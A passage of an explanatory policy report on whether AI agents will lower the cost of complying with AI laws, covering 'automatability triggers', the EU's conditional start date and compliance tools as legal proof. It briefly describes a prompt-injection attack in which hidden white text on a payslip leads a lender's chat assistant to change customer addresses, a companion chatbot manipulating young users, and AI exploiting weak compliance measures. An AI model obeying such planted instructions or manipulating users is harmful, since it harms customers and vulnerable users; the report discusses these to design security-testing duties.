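Their first premise is that compliance is expensive. California estimated the initial cost of its 2018 consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and by one estimate the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. The burden is heaviest for small firms. In a podcast, *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier says that updating a privacy policy may cost a start-up $5,000 in legal fees, when a typical start-up's total spending is about $55,000 a month.

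The second premise is that AI agents will take over a growing share of the work people do at computers. The third is that much of the work AI laws require is of this kind. It follows that progress in AI lowers the cost of regulating AI. A country could then have the same safety for less money, or more safety for the same money.

| Likely to become much cheaper | Likely to stay expensive |
|---|---|
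| Automated red teaming and safety benchmarks | Red teaming that has to involve people |
| Many cybersecurity measures | Physical security at a data centre |
| Training methods that use feedback from AI | Training methods that use human ratings |
| Tracking new laws and rewriting internal procedures | Fixed waiting periods, such as six months before releasing a model's weights |
| Transparency reports, staff training, letters to regulators | |

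O'Keefe and Frazier describe their claim as fairly modest, and in this form it is hard to dispute. One of their own examples shows how modest it has to be. Quality rules account for an estimated 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% of the cost of steel. AI could write the inspection reports, but someone would still have to make and test better steel. The argument also depends on tools being accurate as well as cheap, and the agents that audited the fictional company RecPlast were cheap but not accurate.

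### Ohm's stronger claim

Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, goes much further in *Toward Compliance Zero*. He expects AI to bring compliance costs so close to zero that most regulations will impose "no compliance burden whatsoever". He reasons that compliance is mostly simpler legal work, such as reading rules, summarising documents and writing reports, so any effect AI has on lawyers will reach compliance staff sooner. He goes through the EU AI Act and concludes that software can do at least part of every burdensome task in it.

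He allows some exceptions. Cybersecurity will still need experts, at least for now. Software can't fully automate compliance with a rule that requires people to meet, such as a duty to consult the public or have the board review a decision. Ambiguous rules will also be hard to automate, which affects laws that require an "appropriate" level of security.

The two sides disagree partly because they count different costs. Ohm counts the paperwork, including the judgement that goes into it, but not the changes the law requires in a firm's products or behaviour. O'Keefe and Frazier count both. Suppose the lender spends €40,000 a year on compliance paperwork, €60,000 on phoning customers before address changes and €50,000 on reviewing loan data. If AI cuts the cost of paperwork by 95%, Ohm's measure falls to €2,000, while the wider measure falls by only 25%, from €150,000 to €112,000. A voice model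 might one day make the phone calls as well, but Ohm's measure would not include that saving.

Once the definitions are clear, O'Keefe and Frazier still differ from Ohm on two points. They expect the costs that AI can't remove to be larger than he does. They also object that his forecast, even if correct, is little help to a legislature that has to decide before costs have fallen.

Courts may expand an existing duty when software makes it easier to meet, without waiting for legislatures to act. Ohm describes a German copyright case against LAION, a non-profit that publishes lists of image addresses used for training AI. Copyright owners can opt out of data mining if they do so in "machine readable" form. The Hamburg trial court reasoned that ordinary terms of service could qualify, because language models can now read them. This remark didn't decide the case, since the court cleared LAION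 under a separate exception for research.

No one seems to have directly rebutted O'Keefe and Frazier. The closest paper is *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), which is about access to lawyers. A summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) lists three bottlenecks: regulatory barriers, adversarial dynamics and the errors of human oversight. The second has a parallel in compliance, because if reports cost almost nothing to write, regulators may ask for ten times as many, and people will have to check them. Ohm raises a related concern that cheap compliance could tempt legislators to write laws too complex for people to follow.

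### Rules that wait for the tools

O'Keefe and Frazier propose settling the question of timing with an "automatability trigger". The legislature passes a rule now, but it takes effect only when tools can meet it cheaply. Frazier compares this to existing "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until a condition is met, such as a new privacy agency hiring enough staff.

Their example is an invented law, with placeholder numbers, against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can identify such models. The system must have at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every regulated firm on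 fair terms, and summarise its analysis for human review.

The quality condition would be hard to verify. By the same calculation as for sampling verdicts, a tester would need to run the tool on 299 dangerous models, with no misses, to be 95% confident that it misses at most 1%. Few models that expensive are likely to have the dangerous ability. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, since the draft leaves room for "reasonable discretion", but that evidence would not establish the 1% miss rate with the same confidence.

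The price condition is also limited because it caps the cost of finding out whether the law covers a model, but not the sales a developer loses if the model is covered. O'Keefe and Frazier say firms under a trigger are guaranteed costs below the cap at all times, but their sample text checks the price only once, so a vendor could raise it the following year. The sample text also doesn't force the Secretary to decide, and they concede in a shorter Lawfare article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, that a government opposed to regulation could stall.

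### A trigger for security testing

Suppose a legislature wants small lenders to test their chat assistants for prompt injection every quarter. A trigger that avoids some of these problems might read:

```
The duty applies six months after the cybersecurity agency finds
that two tools from unrelated vendors each
  (a) detect at least 80 of 100 planted weaknesses that the
      vendor has never seen, and
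  (b) cost no more than €10,000 a year for the median small lender.
The agency must decide every January and publish its reasons.
The duty applies from 1 January 2030 in any case.
```

Condition (a) uses planted weaknesses so that the agency knows the right answers, and keeps them hidden from vendors so that they cannot tune their tools to the test. Condition (b) is harder to apply than it looks. The next table gives invented yearly costs for a trial with three lenders.

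| Lender | Licence only | With staff time | With repairs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded last year, modern software | €4,000 | €7,000 | €12,000 |
| The lender in this report's example | €4,000 | €11,000 | €31,000 |
| Twenty-year-old software | €4,000 | €31,000 | €181,000 |

The median lender's cost is within the cap if the agency counts only the licence, but exceeds it by €1,000 if the agency also counts the hours staff spend on set-up and false alarms. If the trial used volunteers and most were young firms, the median would fall below the cap again. It would be best to select firms at random and count staff time but not repairs. Repairs are the purpose of the rule, and counting them would give the firms with the most weaknesses the strongest argument for delay.

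Whoever supplies the figures can influence the date. Lenders can report long hours to postpone the duty, and vendors can quote low prices to win customers. Neutral estimates also differ widely. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* compared official figures with estimates from three language models. For the first year of one proposed federal reporting rule, the official estimate was 333 hours, while ChatGPT gave 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Two of the three models were fairly close to the official figure here, although AEI takes its comparisons as a sign that officials underestimate costs. The agency should therefore measure the hours in a trial that it runs and pays for itself.

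Developers might also try to keep the rule from starting by refusing to build the tools it depends on. When Alan Rozenshtein, the podcast's host, raised this, O'Keefe replied that an agreement among developers not to build them would probably break antitrust law, and that outside companies could build them on openly available models. Frazier added that governments could pay for them. Both replies are reasonable for a large market, but a tool that only forty small lenders need may not attract anyone to build it.

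### Harm before the trigger

The worst case is an attack that happens before the rule takes effect. O'Keefe and Frazier argue in Lawfare that AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk, at least where risk grows with general ability. Many risks don't grow that way. The white text on the payslip works because the assistant is easy to fool and can change addresses, and a weaker model may be easier to fool. Frazier also points out in the podcast that a companion chatbot can manipulate young users without much computing power.

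A low cap can also delay a rule that is already worthwhile. Suppose testing would cost a lender €30,000 this year, €15,000 next year and €7,500 the year after, and would prevent €40,000 of harm each year. With a cap of €10,000, the duty to test would start in the third year, and society would lose a net benefit of €10,000 per lender in the first year and €25,000 in the second. If testing prevented only €12,000 of harm a year, waiting until the third year would be right. The cap should therefore depend on the harm a rule prevents, although a legislature might set it lower to keep small firms in business.

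Rozenshtein suggested California's car emission rules as a different model. The state has often set limits before the technology to meet them existed, and left manufacturers to develop it by a deadline. Frazier accepted that a trigger favours delay, and floated a rule that starts after 18 months or three years even if no tool exists. O'Keefe defends triggers on political grounds. He thinks the usual outcome without one is no law at all, so a conditional promise is better than a vague plan to revisit the subject. He also said that triggers suit problems where no catastrophe is likely before the tools arrive, and that legislators have to judge which problems those are.

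### The EU's conditional start date

The EU came close to adopting a trigger of its own, though it concerned guidance rather than automation and set no limit on cost. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have started the AI Act's high-risk duties after the Commission decided that enough support for compliance existed, such as technical standards or official guidelines. The duties would have started six months after that decision for uses such as credit scoring, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. Without a decision, they would have started on the dates that now apply.

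Business groups disagreed about whether the rules' start dates should depend on standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the small-business association SME United considered this link necessary, while CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned of a "moving target" because the Commission could start the countdown to the rules taking effect at any time. In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Denmark also supported fixed deadlines but wanted official guidance at least six months before them.

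Cuatrecasas reports that the Council and the Parliament both rejected the conditional mechanism. According to the European Parliament's press release on its final vote, *AI Act* (2026), the postponement is meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

The legislators kept the Commission's two final dates and removed its power to start earlier. The lender can now plan for December 2027. But if good standards had appeared this month and the Commission had confirmed them at once, the duties could have applied from June 2027, protecting applicants half a year sooner. If the standards are late, the lender will have to comply without them. A trigger based on automation would probably face the same objection about uncertainty, because AI progress is even harder to predict than the work of a standards committee.

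### Using a tool as proof

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators approve suitable tools and treat firms that use them properly more favourably. These firms might face fewer inspections, and in an enforcement case the regulator might presume that they had complied unless it could show otherwise. The strongest version would treat use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence claims. Firms that manipulated the tool or gave it incomplete information would lose the benefit.

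The strongest version would treat using a compliance tool as intended as conclusive proof of care. The lender in the previous section's example had used its tool that way, so the customers whose loan applications leaked after the tool skipped a backup could not have sued the lender for negligence. A presumption of care that the customers could challenge would be fairer, because they could point to the drop in the number of files checked.

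Research on other laws gives a more general reason for caution. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying what they had to do. Many wrote policies, set up complaints procedures and ran training. She called these symbolic structures, because they show that an employer is paying attention to the law whether or not they change how anyone is treated. In 2011, she and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked.

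Some compliance structures work. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared 708 American workplaces and found that diversity training did little to raise the share of women and Black people in management, while making particular staff responsible for that goal did considerably more. A language model can produce a training course in minutes but can't take responsibility for the result, so automation lowers the cost of training, the less effective measure.

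Cheaper compliance also makes documents less informative. A security policy that took an employee three weeks to write was at least weak evidence that someone had thought about security. If software writes it in a minute, a regulator learns almost nothing from it, as buyers of the near-identical reports in the Delve dispute may have found.

In the podcast, Rozenshtein asked whether firms would optimise for the automated measure and neglect its purpose. Frazier answered that they would have little reason to, because the proposal lets them carry on as before and doesn't necessarily reward them for a good result. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, because the fewer inspections and protection from lawsuits it describes are both rewards. O'Keefe was more cautious. He expects AI to exploit weak measures more aggressively than people do, but thinks it could also help regulators find the weaknesses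 while drafting them.

The effect depends largely on what the approved tool examines. If it reads the lender's policies, the lender can pass by having another program improve them. If it sends the assistant 500 payslips with hidden instructions and counts how many addresses change, the lender has to fix the assistant or at least train it against that kind of payslip. Cheaper testing could therefore reduce symbolic compliance if regulators use the savings to ask for test results instead of documents.

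### Paying for tools and automating the regulator

Governments and charities could speed up development of the tools that regulation needs. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest curated datasets, subsidised computing power, working prototypes for existing laws and early access to restricted models. They also mention advance market commitments, in which a buyer commits to buying a product before it has been developed. For the testing duty above, a government could promise to buy licences for the first 200 small lenders once two tools meet condition (a). That would help make up for the small market, and the quality test would keep the government from paying for software that only produces reports.

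Regulators could automate their own work too. Their software could draft several versions of a rule, analyse companies' comments on each, and answer requests for guidance. O'Keefe guesses that an answer now takes months and might take seconds with automation. He and Frazier would let firms submit confidential material that no human official reads unless a dispute arises, so firms could ask for advice without fear of giving regulators evidence against them.

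This would help the lender, which wants to know whether a planned retraining counts as a significant change under the AI Act. But O'Keefe imagines that a firm could later defend itself by showing that the regulator's system had approved its plan. A wrong answer would then protect every firm that had received it. With that protection, landlords who followed the wrong advice from New York's chatbot could have legally refused tenants with rent vouchers. If the regulator and the lender used similar models, the lender's own software might also fail to detect the mistake.

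O'Keefe and Frazier accept that only humans should do some tasks of government. A regulator could let software answer routine questions immediately and have an official confirm any answer that a firm wants to rely on in court. The official would need to see the material behind the question, so a firm that wanted a binding answer would have to give up some confidentiality.
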